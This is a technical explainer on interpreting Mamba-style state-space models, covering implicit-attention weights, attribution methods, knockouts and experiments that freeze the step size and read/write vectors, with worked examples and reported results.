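| Token 4 | 0.010 | 0.024 | 1.810 | 0.100 |

The third token keeps only 13.5% of what came before it, so the weights in the first two columns are close to zero from the third row onwards. If the tokens' contents are 5, 3, 1 and 4, the last output is 0.050 + 0.073 + 1.810 + 0.400 = 2.333, the same value the recurrence gives.

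If the third token's step size were 0.1, the first token's weight in the last output would rise from 0.010 to 0.067, even though the first and last tokens are unchanged. The second token's weight would rise by the same factor, from 0.024 to 0.164. Within a single mode, a token with a large step size therefore scales down all earlier tokens equally and cannot remove one while keeping another. In softmax attention, by contrast, a token with a high score reduces the weights of all the others, including those that come after it.

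When a channel has several modes, its weight is the sum of the modes' weights. If the channel also had a mode that decays a tenth as fast, the first token's weight in that mode would still be 0.079 at the last token. So a strong token can clear the fast modes while the slow ones keep much of the earlier text.

### The masked-matrix form of Mamba-2

A Mamba-2 head has a single decay rate, so the decay separates from the read and write vectors. Lahoti and colleagues write the whole layer as

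Y = (L ⊙ C Bᵀ) X

Each row of X holds one token's content, and the same rows of C and B hold its read and write vectors. The entry of C Bᵀ in row t and column j is the dot product C_t · B_j, which measures how well token t's read vector matches token j's write vector. The mask L holds the decay and the step size, with α_t … α_{j+1} Δ_j on and below the diagonal and zeros above it.

In the four-token example, every dot product is 1, so the table is the same as the mask. Unlike softmax weights, the weights here can be negative. If C_4 · B_1 were −3, for instance, the first token's weight in the last output would be −0.030.

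If the entries of L on and below the diagonal are all 1, the formula reduces to linear attention, which uses the dot products directly as weights. Mamba-3 has the same form with a different mask, because it writes part of each token one step late. For t > j, its entry works out as

α_t … α_{j+1} (λ_j Δ_j + (1 − λ_{j+1}) Δ_{j+1})

so a token's weight also depends on the step size of the token after it.

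Some recurrent networks correspond to attention more closely than others. *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention* (2023) shows how to set a gated recurrent network's weights so that it reproduces any given linear attention layer. Training produced this solution in linear recurrent networks with multiplicative interactions, but not in LSTMs or GRUs. The LSTM construction needs a very specific configuration, which may explain the difference.

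### From thousands of matrices to one map

A Transformer layer has one attention matrix per head, whereas a selective layer has one per mode in every channel, or 32,768 in a layer of Mamba-370M. Summing the matrices across each channel's modes involves no approximation and leaves one matrix for each of the 2,048 channels. Ali and colleagues point out that these matrices share much of their structure because all channels use the same read and write vectors.

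To get one map per layer, Ali and colleagues average the matrices over channels. The result is no longer exact, because each channel's weights multiply different content, and a weight of 0.5 in one channel cancels a weight of −0.5 in another even if both matter. To combine layers, they use attention rollout, a method designed for Transformers. It adds the identity matrix to each layer's map, to represent the connection that carries a token past the layer, and then multiplies the maps together. A third method, Mamba-Attribution, multiplies each layer's averaged weights by averaged gradients for a chosen class, sets negative results to zero, and combines the layers in the same way.

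They tested these maps on image classifiers that read a picture as a sequence of patches. One test blacked out pixels in order of relevance and tracked the model's accuracy, which should fall quickly if the most relevant pixels go first and slowly if the least relevant go first. The other measured how well the map overlapped with a human-drawn outline of the object. All scores are percentages.

| Map | Model | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Overlap with outline |
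|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | Mamba | 17.27 | 34.03 | 45.09 |
| Averaged weights | Transformer | 20.69 | 40.77 | 36.94 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.81 | 41.87 | 51.51 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.60 | 43.53 | 47.85 |
| Attribution | Mamba | 16.62 | 39.63 | 54.24 |
| Attribution | Transformer | 15.35 | 48.09 | 60.63 |

The maps for Mamba are about as useful as those for the Transformer, but no method is best for Mamba on every test. Ali and colleagues warn against using the table to decide which model is easier to explain. Mamba may be more sensitive to black patches, which would lower its scores in both deletion tests. The overlap test assumes that the classifier relies on the object, so it would give a low score to a correct map of a model that relied on the background.

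In the conference version, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2025) added an experiment with language models answering school science questions. They started from an empty prompt, restored the words in order of relevance and measured how quickly the model recovered its answer. Mamba-Attribution scored 0.915 on a 1.3-billion-parameter Mamba, and an established Transformer method scored 0.909 on a Transformer of similar size.

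### The rest of the Mamba block

The weights so far cover only the recurrence. In a Mamba-1 block, the short convolution and an activation function called SiLU come before it, and the output gate comes after it.

Zimerman, Ali and Wolf (*Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, 2024) include the activation, output gate and convolution by treating each nonlinear step as multiplication by a number that depends on the input. SiLU(s) equals σ(s) × s, so the multiplier is σ(s). The output gate becomes another multiplier and the convolution becomes a matrix. Multiplying all of these with the recurrence's weights gives a single weight matrix that covers these steps as well as the recurrence. The same approach also works for Mamba-2's normalisation and for the recurrent designs Griffin and RWKV. Zimerman and colleagues report that this matrix gives better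 explanations in both vision and language than the recurrence's weights alone.

The product reproduces the block's output exactly, but there are other ways to divide credit among the tokens. If two neighbouring tokens each contribute 1 to the convolution, SiLU(2) is 1.762, so this method gives each token 0.881. Applying SiLU to each contribution separately would give each token 0.731 and leave the remaining 0.30 unassigned.

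Pitorro and Treviso (*LaTIM*, 2025) use the separate version, which gave the smallest error of the approximations they tried. They also trained a Mamba without this SiLU, which makes their decomposition exact, and report that it performed as well on its task. Their larger change is to keep each token's contribution as a vector across all channels and reduce it to a number only after the gate and the output projection, so opposite signs in different channels no longer cancel.

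The test used a copying task, where the correct source of every output token is known. The table gives average precision, which is higher when a method ranks the correct source tokens near the top. MambaLRP, an earlier method that passes relevance backwards through the network, exists only for Mamba-1.

| Method | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit attention (Ali and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.49 |
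| Mamba-Attribution | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| MambaLRP | 0.22 | – |
| LaTIM, length of the contribution | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| LaTIM, shrinkage of the output without it | 0.47 | 0.71 |

The gain is large for Mamba-2 and modest for Mamba-1. The task specifies which token the model must copy but not the route the information takes, so a method could score lower for correctly showing that the information passed through an intermediate token.

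### When a small weight belongs to an important token

Because the weights include the decay, they tend to favour recent tokens. In the image models, Ali and colleagues found that, averaged over the test set, the patches nearest the token used for classification had the most influence on it.

Jiang, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Stateful Token Reduction for Long-Video Hybrid VLMs*. They were trying to speed up a 12-billion-parameter model that combines Mamba and attention layers to answer questions about long videos, by discarding the roughly three quarters of video tokens least relevant to the question. Ranking the tokens by the full implicit-attention weight lowered average accuracy by up to 8.1 points, because in some layers the decay left early tokens with weights near zero even when they were relevant. Ranking them by the match between the read vector and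 the step-scaled write vector, without the decay, worked much better. With this score in the Mamba layers and ordinary attention scores in the attention layers, average accuracy was 61.98%, compared with 61.97% when every token was kept.

The full weight still correctly measures what a token contributed to that layer's output. The failure comes from using it to decide which tokens matter to the rest of the model. A token with almost no remaining effect on one Mamba layer's state may still matter to a later attention layer, which can access it directly.

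Attribution for video classifiers raises the same issue. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) expands only the state from which the classifier computes its prediction. The split is exact within each block, but READ has to approximate how each block's output affects the final score. In these models, one scan runs backwards through the video and ends at the classifier's token, so the first frame comes just before that token and its contribution decays least. On one dataset, MambaLRP ranked the first frame highest in 67% of clips and READ in 28%, against about 6% by chance. Part of this difference comes from a correction in READ, which divides each frame's score by the square root of a measure of how much could have reached the classifier from that position. The corrected score therefore no longer directly measures what the recurrence passed on.

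In 53% to 59% of instructional video clips, READ's top-ranked frame fell within the step that human annotators had marked, compared with 47% to 50% for MambaLRP and 44% to 52% for random scores. When Trędowicz and colleagues inserted and removed parts of the videos, READ identified the important frames better than MambaLRP on two of three datasets, but MambaLRP identified the important regions within frames better on all three.

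### Cutting the links between tokens

Attribution scores suggest which earlier tokens matter, and one can test this by deleting a weight and rerunning the model. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, using 672 factual prompts, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that every model in the main comparison completed correctly. They zeroed the weights from chosen tokens to the last token in a window of nine consecutive layers, moved the window through the network, and recorded the change in the correct answer's probability.

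In Mamba-1, Mamba-2, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba and the Transformer GPT-2, cutting the links from the subject ("Beats Music") caused a marked drop when the window covered the later-middle layers. Links from the words that express the relation ("is owned by") mattered mainly in the later layers of the Mamba models but in the earliest layers of GPT-2. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 also depended heavily on the first token of the prompt.

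Endy and colleagues then sorted the channels by their trained decay rates and cut the subject's links in one third of them at a time. Cutting the links in the slowest-decaying third had nearly the same effect as cutting them in every channel, and cutting them in the fastest-decaying third had little or none. Here the trained weights were enough, without the step sizes, to identify the channels that carry the fact to the end of the prompt.

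The size of these effects depends on the window. Nine layers make up 37.5% of the smallest models, which degraded much more than the larger ones, and narrower windows gave smaller effects in the same places. In Mamba-1 and Falcon-Mamba, cutting the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers raised the correct answer's probability to nearly 1, whatever it had been before, and this result remains unexplained. Deleting weights puts a model in conditions that did not occur in training, so a change in its output does not always show what the deleted link normally does.

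A knockout also removes only part of a token's influence, because it cuts the token's direct contribution to the output but not its effect on the memory of earlier tokens. In the four-token example, cutting the link from the third token to the last removes 1.810 from the output and leaves 0.524. The third token's large step size is still in place, so the first two tokens stay almost erased. If a filler token with a step size of 0.1 and no content took its place, the first two tokens would contribute 0.335 and 0.491, and the output would be 1.226. The knockout also leaves the convolution unchanged, so some information can still pass between neighbouring tokens.

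### Giving the gates a share of the credit

All the weights above are computed with the step sizes and the read and write vectors held fixed, so they cannot explain why the third token's step size was 2. In *MambaLIFT*, Kakati and Puhan (2026) try to account for these quantities by explaining the difference between a run on the real image and a run on a reference such as random noise.

Suppose in the reference run a layer keeps 50% of a state of 2, and in the real run it keeps 90% of a state of 4. The retained amount rises from 1 to 3.6. The change in retention alone would add 0.8, the change in the state alone would add 1, and the remaining 0.8 comes from the two changing together. MambaLIFT splits that remaining 0.8 equally, attributing 1.2 in total to the retention and 1.4 to the state. A similar rule divides each write among its step size, write vector and content, and the shares add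 up to the difference in the model's final score between the two runs.

Kakati and Puhan compared MambaLIFT with MambaLRP by replacing pixels in order of relevance. When they used the average colour as the replacement, MambaLIFT scored 4.16 against MambaLRP's 3.88 on a small image model and 3.81 against 3.72 on a larger one. When they used blurred pixels, the two methods performed about equally. The maps also depend heavily on the reference. Those made with black and average-colour references had a rank correlation of only 0.11.

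Even with the gates included, a signal's share of the credit does not predict the effect of changing that signal. Kakati and Puhan reset individual signals in the small model to their reference values and compared the change in the model's score with the share MambaLIFT had assigned to each signal. With noise references, the correlation was 0.29 for the written content and −0.09 for the step sizes, read vectors and write vectors combined. MambaLIFT attributed 30% of the score difference to memory carried between steps, but removing that memory everywhere raised the score by 29% of the difference.

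## Freezing one input-dependent signal at a time

Shares of credit are a poor guide to what a signal does, so an analyst has to change the signal and see what happens. In a freezing test, the analyst holds only one of the step size Δ, the write vector B and the read vector C at its average over a sample of text, lets the other two vary, and reruns the layer on the same input.

For example, suppose a mode's entry in B is 2 at names and 0.2 at all other tokens, and one token in ten is a name, so the entry averages 0.38. With B frozen at its average, the mode scales every token's input by the same factor, and the layer loses any benefit it got from treating names differently. Endy and colleagues instead cut the links from a token, which removes that token's contribution but leaves the signals unchanged.

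With all three signals frozen, the layer is a time-invariant convolution. An input from k steps ago contributes to a channel's output with the fixed weight

the sum over i of C_i exp(k Δ A_i) Δ B_i

where Δ, B and C are averages and i runs over the modes.

### Splitting a channel's output into modes

The result of a freezing test depends on what the analyst measures afterwards. In *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models*, Raktim Bhattacharya measured which modes carry a layer's output. The modes of a Mamba-1 channel never mix, so the output is an exact sum of one contribution per mode, plus the skip connection's share. Mode i contributes

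m_{t,i} = g_t C_{t,i} h_{t,i}

at token t, where g_t is the output gate. Removing a mode's contribution leaves the others as they were.

To find the cost of removing several modes over a stretch of text, Bhattacharya computes a Gram matrix, whose entry G_ij is the sum over tokens of m_{t,i} m_{t,j}. The squared output error from dropping a set of modes is the sum of all entries whose row and column both belong to that set. Here are the contributions of three modes over two tokens:

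| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Token 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The Gram matrix has rows (10, 5, −4), (5, 5, −3) and (−4, −3, 2), and its diagonal entries are the modes' energies. Dropping mode 3 alone gives a squared error of 2. Dropping modes 2 and 3 together gives a smaller squared error, 5 + 2 − 3 − 3 = 1, because their contributions partly cancel.

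One pass through the text is enough to compute the matrix, which gives the error for every possible set of modes. When Bhattacharya removed modes in running models, the errors matched these predictions to about one part in a million across 4,464 combinations of model, layer, text and number of modes. The formula predicts the error in a single layer's output but not the effect on the whole model, because removing modes also changes what later layers receive. Mamba-2 normalises the recurrence's output in a way that mixes the modes, so the split holds only before that step.

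### The important modes change with the text

Bhattacharya then compared two ways of choosing which half of the modes to keep. The first keeps the same modes for every text, chosen by their average energy on separate calibration texts. The second keeps the modes with the most energy in the text being processed. The migration gap ρ is the second method's error divided by the first's.

Suppose a channel has two modes and can keep one. Their energies are 9 and 1 in a passage of prose, and 1 and 9 in a passage of code. Always keeping the first mode drops an energy of 1 in the prose and 9 in the code, or 10 in total. Keeping the stronger mode in each passage drops 1 each time, or 2 in total. The error is the square root of the dropped energy, so ρ, the ratio of the second error to the first, is √(2/10), or about 0.45. If the same mode were stronger in both passages, ρ would be 1.

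The experiment used five Mamba-1 models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the 7-billion-parameter Falcon-Mamba, and two Mamba-2 models. Each processed 96 passages of 1,024 tokens, split equally among English prose, code and technical text. The fixed set was chosen using half the passages and tested on the other half. At the most affected layer of each model, ρ was between 0.44 and 0.57, so the fixed set had about twice the error of the set chosen from the text.

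In the smaller Mamba-1 models, the affected layers were clustered at 60% to 75% of the network's depth, and in the last layers a fixed set of modes did as well as a chosen one. In the larger models, the affected layers were scattered. The affected layers spread their output over effectively five to eight modes, compared with about two at either end of the network. Modes with long time constants moved in and out of the top half most often, which makes sense because a slow mode retains input from the recent text.

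Part of the gap would appear even if usage varied only at random, because only one of the two sets was chosen using the test passage. A better check is whether the top modes differ more between kinds of text than within one kind. They did in all 368 layers, but by a median factor of only 1.15 to 1.32, depending on the model. In a pilot study the factor was 1.28, below the target of 1.5 that Bhattacharya had set in advance.

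### Which signal moves them

The freezing test gives stronger evidence. Bhattacharya reran each layer with one signal held at its average and recomputed ρ. The Mamba-1 figures are medians over the four most affected layers, and the Mamba-2 figures are medians over all layers.

| | Mamba-1, 130M | Mamba-2, 130M | Mamba-2, 780M |
|---|---|---|---|
| All signals live | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| B frozen | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
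| C frozen | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Δ frozen | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

When B is frozen, a fixed set of modes works almost as well as a set chosen based on the text. Freezing C removes part of the difference between the two, and freezing Δ removes almost none of it.

The layer's equations make this result likely. All modes in a Mamba-1 channel share one step size, so it can strengthen one mode relative to another only through their decay, whereas B and C have a separate value for each mode. The gap is also measured between modes within a channel, so it would barely change if the step size scaled the whole channel up or down.

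Two controls test the attribution to B. Freezing B might have changed ρ merely by changing the strength of the output, but matching the frozen layer's total energy to the original's moved ρ only from 0.964 to 0.968. The other control froze C and Δ but not B, and ρ was 0.87. Bhattacharya concludes that B is largely sufficient to produce the migration. That seems too strong, since 0.87 is less than half the way from 1 to the original 0.70. Most of the effect requires B, but much of it also requires the other signals.

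The same behaviour appeared in a two-layer Mamba trained on a synthetic signal that switched between two known regimes. A linear classifier identified the active regime from the mode energies with 100% accuracy. In the language models, a similar classifier classified text as prose, code or technical writing with 99.7% accuracy, although these categories are easy to tell apart.

### Choosing the modes in advance

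If a model uses different modes for different texts, keeping only the modes each text needs might speed it up. With half its modes, chosen using the same text it was scored on, Mamba-130M reached a perplexity of 11.84, better than the full model's 12.38. Keeping the same half for every text gave 14.16. For Falcon-Mamba, the perplexities were 4.44 with half the modes chosen per text, 4.48 with the full model and 4.82 with a fixed half.

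No one could use this selection in practice, because it reads the tokens that the model is supposed to predict. Bhattacharya therefore also chose the modes from the first 512 tokens of each passage and scored the model on the rest:

| Perplexity on the second half | All modes | Fixed half | Half chosen from first 512 tokens | Half chosen from scored passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 10.37 | 12.19 | 11.69 | 10.14 |
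| Mamba-790M | 6.78 | 7.49 | 7.33 | 6.60 |

Choosing the modes in advance recovered about a quarter of the gain in the smaller model and 18% in the larger, and the advantage over the complete model disappeared. Using one set of modes for each kind of text recovered only 2% to 6% of the gain. The set of important modes changes substantially within a few hundred tokens, so knowing that a passage is code does little to predict which modes will matter next.

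A poor choice of modes hurts some tasks more than others. On LAMBADA, which requires the wider context, choosing a fixed half of the modes cut the accuracy of Mamba-790M from 63% to 41%. On two question-answering tests that need little long-range memory, it made almost no difference. For Mamba-130M, ranking modes by how active their step sizes were gave a perplexity of 52.5, far worse than ranking them by energy but better than the 127 from choosing at random.

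### What each signal adds in training

These results seem to conflict with the original Mamba paper, which called Δ the most important of the three signals. In 2023, Gu and Dao trained language models of about 360 million parameters in which different signals depended on the input and the rest were trained constants:

| Signals that depend on the input | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B | 10.15 |
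| C | 9.98 |
| Δ | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
| All three | 8.71 |

Δ is the best choice if only one signal can depend on the input, since it lowers perplexity by 1.12. Once B and C depend on the input, making Δ do so too lowers perplexity by only 0.41. Making B and C constant in the full layer raises perplexity by 1.10, compared with 0.41 for making Δ constant. This compares two signals with one, but it shows that the ranking depends on which other signals already depend on the input.

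Each model in the experiment was trained with its constants in place, like the simplified LSTMs of Levy and colleagues, so its other weights could learn to compensate for a missing signal. The perplexities therefore measure how much input dependence helps training, whereas freezing a signal after training measures how much the finished model relies on it.

Another of Gu and Dao's experiments agrees well with the mode measurements. When B and C were constant, increasing the number of modes per channel from 1 to 16 lowered perplexity only from 9.88 to 9.81. When B and C depended on the input, the same increase lowered it from 9.73 to 8.71. Extra modes are of little use unless the model can selectively write tokens to them and read from them. Soydan and colleagues likewise found in an ablation that input-dependent B and C made their layer considerably more expressive, even though its decay rates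 already depended on the input.

### Retention, primacy and recency

The step size has a clearer role in how long a memory lasts because, as *Sessa* also notes, steps near zero preserve the state. These steps preserve all of a channel's modes at once, so the step size can determine how long a memory lasts without changing which modes rank highest.

*Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) studies retention in Falcon-Mamba and a 1.4-billion-parameter Mamba. The models read a list of statements such as "Mike likes Sara" and then had to complete one of them. They recalled statements at the start and end of the list better than those in the middle. Psychologists find both advantages in human memory and call them primacy (for early items) and recency (for late items).

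To explain primacy, Airlangga and colleagues multiplied each channel's transitions over the whole list to find channels in which more than 70% of the modes retained at least 70% of their initial content. These channels were concentrated in a few layers. Setting their transitions to zero at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while doing the same to an equal number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

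This is good evidence that a small group of slow channels carries the first item, but it does not show that their step sizes have to respond to the text. A channel may be slow simply because its trained decay rates or its usual step size are small. Setting the transition to zero removes the memory itself, whereas freezing Δ would remove only the variation in how fast the memory fades.

The model recalls later statements better because they have passed through fewer transitions and so decayed less. Inserting random tokens before the question lowered recall, most noticeably for the latest statements. Initializing one layer's state with random values between 0 and 1 instead of zero improved recall of the middle statements, which suggests that starting from zero gives the first statements some of their advantage.

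Airlangga and colleagues also link the step size Δ to repetition. Models recalled the middle of the list less well when every statement used the same verb. In separate sequences where one token recurred at regular intervals, the average step size was smaller when the token recurred more often. Smaller steps slow forgetting, so faster decay cannot explain the worse recall. Smaller steps also weaken each write, which could explain it. But in this part of the study the researchers only recorded Δ and did not freeze it to see whether recall of the middle statements changed.

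### Steering "delta-sensitive" subspaces

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) claim that Δ plays a causal role in language models. They identify layer 20 of Mamba-130M as a bottleneck and multiply some of its activations by a constant while the model runs. They report that this improves performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks, with settings tuned only on general text.

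Mohan and colleagues call the activations they amplify "delta-sensitive", but they select them by how much their values vary across texts. In their conference slides, they equate high variance with sensitivity to Δ. An activation can vary just as much because B, C or the layer's input varies, and the selection does not hold any of these fixed. It also includes most of the components, 668 of 768. Of these, they amplified 435 fivefold and 155 twofold, according to how much next-token accuracy changed when they set each one to zero.

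The controls leave unclear what the selected components do. Mohan and colleagues report a gain of 17.5% on IFEval, an instruction-following test. But when they compared steering targets on the same test, amplifying the chosen components left accuracy at 72.5%, the same as without steering, while amplifying random components lowered it to 67%. In another test, setting the whole delta-sensitive group to zero raised next-token accuracy from 63.5% to 78%. If both amplifying and removing a group can help, little can be inferred from the intervention about what the group contributes, and even less about Δ.

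Mohan and colleagues trace the bottleneck to a bias in the formula for the step size Δ. That bias is fixed after training and is the same for every text, so even if it is as influential as they report, its influence is evidence about the part of Δ that doesn't depend on the input. A test of the input-dependent part would hold constant the other terms inside the softplus and leave the bias unchanged.

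### Freezing the signals in a running model

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) froze input-dependent signals one at a time in complete MambaVision models, which classify images with a mixture of Mamba and attention layers. They replaced each signal with either a single average over all images and positions or a separate average for each position in the sequence. With separate averages, the signal could still follow a fixed schedule but could not respond to the image.

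In the smallest model, removing the output of all six Mamba layers lowered accuracy by 3.90 percentage points. Freezing Δ, B and C together at single averages, which turns each layer into a fixed convolution, lowered accuracy by 1.14 points, so the layers retained about 71% of their contribution. Using a separate average for each position lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a loss of 20% of the contribution. The corresponding losses in the two larger models were 32% and 28%.

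The ranking of the signals depended on the kind of average used to freeze them. With a single average, Δ looked most important, since freezing it lowered the score by 0.54 points, compared with 0.27 for B and 0.22 for C. With a separate average for each position, freezing Δ lowered the score by only 0.15 points, while freezing B and C still lowered it by 0.25 and 0.20. Most of Δ's benefit to this model came from varying with position, and the weights could provide that variation without using the image.

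Kousar and Zia applied their method to all 24 layers of Mamba-130M to check that it could detect selection where a task needs it. The input was 256 random tokens followed by the same 256 tokens again. The table shows the drop in the model's prediction loss from the first copy to the second, in nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm).

| Frozen signal | Single average | Average by position |
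|---|---|---|
| None | 5.81 | 5.81 |
| B | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Δ | 0.50 | 2.70 |

Freezing Δ at a single average nearly stopped the copying, but the same kind of freeze in a model of the same size barely changed Bhattacharya's migration gap. The copying experiment froze every layer and measured predictions, whereas the migration-gap experiment froze one layer at a time and measured which modes carried that layer's output.

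A small example shows how both can be right. Take a mode with A = −1 in which one token in every 100 has a step size of 3 and the others have 0.01. The frozen layer uses the average step, 0.0399, for every token. Over 100 tokens, the live and frozen layers forget the same amount, because their step sizes have the same sum. But for content written just after a large step and read 50 tokens later, the live layer retains 61% and the frozen one 14%. Freezing Δ preserves the total amount of forgetting but not its timing, which may matter a great deal for copying and hardly at all for the average ranking of modes.

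Replacing a signal with its average at each position preserves some of that timing. In the copying test, the second copy always began at the same position, so a fixed schedule could still mark the boundary. This may be why freezing Δ at its per-position averages left nearly half the benefit.

B and C are essential to copying for a different reason. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, built a minimal Mamba that recalls values paired with keys. After reading "A 6 B 3", for example, it should answer "B" with "3". They removed the step size and the gates, and set the transition to the identity, so the layer never forgot anything:

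h_t = h_{t-1} + x_t B_tᵀ

The short convolution places each token next to the one before it, so when the layer reads "3", it can compute B from the preceding token "B" and store "3" under that key. When "B" appears again, the layer computes C from it, and C matches that key more closely than any other stored key. Koren and colleagues prove that this works with high probability if the number of state entries grows in proportion to the number of pairs and to the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Recall therefore does not require an input-dependent Δ when the layer has room for everything it reads. The same conclusion would not follow for a long text with much to discard.

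### How freezing tests can mislead

This mechanism depends on a match between B and C, which freezing either one destroys. A large effect from freezing B therefore does not mean that B alone held the information. Liang and Song found a similar problem in Mamba-3, where removing the rotation from only the write or only the read vectors did more damage than removing it from both.

An average may also be a value that the layer never uses. If an entry of B is 1 at half the tokens and −1 at the other half, its average is 0, and freezing it there stops the mode from receiving input. For Δ, the result depends on whether one averages before or after the softplus. Kousar and Zia average the sum inside the softplus. If that sum is −5 at half the tokens and 3 at the rest, the step sizes are 0.007 and 3.05, with an average of 1.53. Freezing the sum at its average, −1, gives a step size of 0.31.

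Some damage comes merely from disturbing the network, whatever the disturbed part was computing. Kousar and Zia measured this for whole layers by replacing a layer's output with its average, then applying a disturbance of exactly the same size with its channels shuffled. For the most damaging layer of the smallest MambaVision, the real replacement lowered accuracy by 1.13 points and the shuffled one by 1.29. The loss therefore reflected the size and location of the disturbance more than the layer's content. In DeiT-Small, an attention-only model, real and shuffled damage differed by up to 8.75 points in one layer, so the comparison can detect content when it matters. Bhattacharya's energy control accounts for the total size of the output but does not restore the usual balance between modes.

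The averages also have to come from images of the same size as those being tested. On larger images, real and shuffled damage differed by 0.23 points when Kousar and Zia recomputed the averages for that size, but the difference disappeared when they reused averages from smaller images.

Other layers can compensate for a frozen signal and mask its effect. Freezing all three signals in one MambaVision layer never reduced performance by more than 0.23 points, but freezing them in all six Mamba layers caused a drop 1.54 times the sum of the separate drops. Someone who tested only one layer at a time would have concluded that the model hardly used selection. Bhattacharya avoids this problem by rerunning each layer on its recorded input, so later layers cannot compensate. For the same reason, the result does not show how much the model's predictions depend on the signal.

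Freezing can reduce a model's accuracy while improving its average loss. With all three signals each frozen at a single average, the smallest MambaVision made more mistakes, but its average loss improved from 0.97 to 0.85. The model had been trained on softened labels and was underconfident, with an average confidence of 61% at 82% accuracy. Freezing raised its average confidence to 73%, with increases on both right and wrong answers.
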